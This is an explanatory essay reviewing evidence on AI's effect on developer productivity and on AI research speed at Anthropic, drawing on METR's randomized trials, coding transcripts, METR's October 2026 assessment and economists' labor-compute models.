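METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
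| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Others joined but held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and 30 to 50% of developers told METR they had done this. One said they avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

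If AI shortens 70% of a developer's tasks by 5% and the other 30% by half, and the tasks are equally long, the average time saving is 18.5%. But if the developer keeps the second group out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully it randomizes the remaining tasks.

Developers also finished fewer of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the longest tasks, the recorded times without AI come from the easier ones, which again makes AI look less useful than it is. Timing also became difficult, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the first task took.

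These problems don't all bias the results in the same direction. Some participants said they chose different kinds of tasks when they used AI, ones that suited it, so a large time saving might not mean an equally large gain in value.

TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The developers' predictions were evidently somewhat informative, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average. But 12% is still small compared with the speedups some developers report. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%, and the highest of many estimates is often partly due to luck.

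METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this form of trial can no longer measure by how much. One alternative is to assign each developer to work either with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment more skewed and small effects harder to detect. Another is to give everyone the same tasks, which would also stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but few of them would then be working on projects they knew.

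### Time savings in coding transcripts

Observing people who use AI as they please avoids the recruitment problem. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, the analysis calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. The time with AI was the number of ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted once even if the person was running three agents, so the method includes the benefit of parallel work, which could not be measured in the trials.

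The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. This is only a correlation among seven people, and some of the extra parallel work may have had little value.

METR treats the factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, mainly because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nice-to-have tool. Of eight code changes that one staff member labeled, 3.5 were of this kind, and they made up 47% of the estimated time without AI. Epoch AI has also used language models to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken without AI. It gives the same warning, because the engineers would otherwise have built less or built something different.

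People use Claude Code mainly on tasks where they expect it to work, and the transcripts don't cover the rest of their day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times her usual speed and four hours in meetings with no speedup. She does in eight hours what used to take 20, so her speedup over the whole day is 2.5 times.

Together, the two corrections can reduce a fourfold time saving in a transcript to a much smaller gain for an employer. If 47% of her coding output is work she would otherwise have skipped, and that work is worth nothing, her four hours of coding replace about 8.5 hours of useful work instead of 16. Adding her four hours of meetings gives 12.5 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a gain of about 1.6 times. This estimate is too low if the extra tools have some value.

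The estimates probably run high as well. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the model against, and the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of them, usually higher. The model tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaint, and it had no way to detect when a later session undid earlier work. When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated factor. The method for counting time with AI may also miss periods without typing, such as half an hour spent reading an agent's code.

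### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither design measures what a whole team achieves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the speed at which Anthropic's models improve as its outcome, because better models are what Anthropic's researchers produce. Their work is high-context, and the agents they used had access to project knowledge and could be corrected by colleagues.

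Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR did not test the unreleased models. It was not paid, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

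Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

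That interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about benchmark difficulty. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

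METR also based its judgment on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered, but readers can't check its conclusion.

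The redacted evidence is not necessarily weak. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain, and METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

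### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic has not randomly withheld AI from part of its staff, so METR had to weigh the other explanations one by one.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Hiring is harder to rule out, since one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

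Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once computing power for experiments is taken into account. This is separate from the power used to train the final model. Researchers whom AI makes faster can test more ideas, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Without AI, the company might not have bought the extra power, so whether to credit AI with the result is partly a matter of definition. A team elsewhere that adopts the same agents but can't expand its laboratory, test equipment or budget should expect a smaller gain.

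The acceleration might also have been a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump could explain the results for the public models alone but thinks the newer internal models rule it out. The blogger dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump fits well if the slope also rises afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value. That is still an acceleration, but a forecast based on 1.63 will show slower growth than one based on 1.9.

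Even if the factor of two were certain, it would apply only to models' scores on tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex work. The assessment is evidence that agents help one unusual team with its high-context work, but it measures that help by the team's product, which is easy to score.

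### Why the same company reports 2, 8 and 12

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) inferred from the eightfold figure that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

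AI can make each researcher much more productive while the company gains much less. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the improvement and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast, because 1/2 + 3/2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

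Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of research labor when computing power for experiments is fixed. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labor. Because the easy ideas would also run out sooner at the higher speed, Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times the labor.

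The result is sensitive to Tadepalli's point about experiments. He uses a model in which

algorithmic progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With computing power fixed, a threefold speedup requires 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, times as much labor. If computing power for experiments has also doubled relative to its old trend, the same speedup requires only about 4.2 times as much labor. The doubling is hypothetical, but it shows that the researchers could be far less than ten times as productive even if METR's factor of two is exactly right.

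A productivity multiplier can also be a stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration of labor as help that is as valuable as letting all technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. It argues that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have reached that level. Cotra's tenfold estimate uses "productivity" in the same sense, but a staff member who answers "12 times" in a poll may be thinking only of the work that went well with AI.

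### Did gains at work rise with horizons?

The studies measure such different things that their results can't form a single trend.

| Evidence | Period | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February to June 2025 | Time per task with AI | 19% longer |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | Time per task with AI | 18% shorter |
| METR's transcripts | January 2026 | Estimated time without AI, divided by time with it | 1.5 to 13 |
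| Anthropic's code | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times the earlier level |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | October 2025 to October 2026 | Rate of improvement in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

The trials provide the best evidence that AI caused a change, but they describe old models. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold during a trial that takes a year to run and publish. Transcripts and company records cover current agents on real projects, but researchers using them have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

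Only the two trials used nearly the same method at different dates, so we can compare their results with horizons at just two points in time. Between the trials, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to around four. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the first trial and 18% less time in the second, which means that developers with AI worked about 1.45 times as fast as before, relative to developers without it. Taken at face value, the difference is a little over two standard errors. The gain from AI rose with the horizon, but the groups of developers were not identical, and selection distorted the second result.

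Two data points are too few to establish the shape of the relation, and they make a very poor basis for a forecast. If each doubling of the horizon multiplies a developer's speed by the same factor, extending the line from four hours to 40 predicts that developers with AI will work 2.3 times as fast as those without. But the statistical uncertainty in the two trials alone is wide enough to include anything from no gain to a fivefold one. That range doesn't account for the missing tasks or for the minutes developers would still spend explaining and checking even with a better model.

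Anthropic's records contain more dates, but the relation is hard to test at a company that builds the models. Longer horizons may speed up its research, and faster research also produces models with longer horizons, so the two would rise together whichever caused the other.
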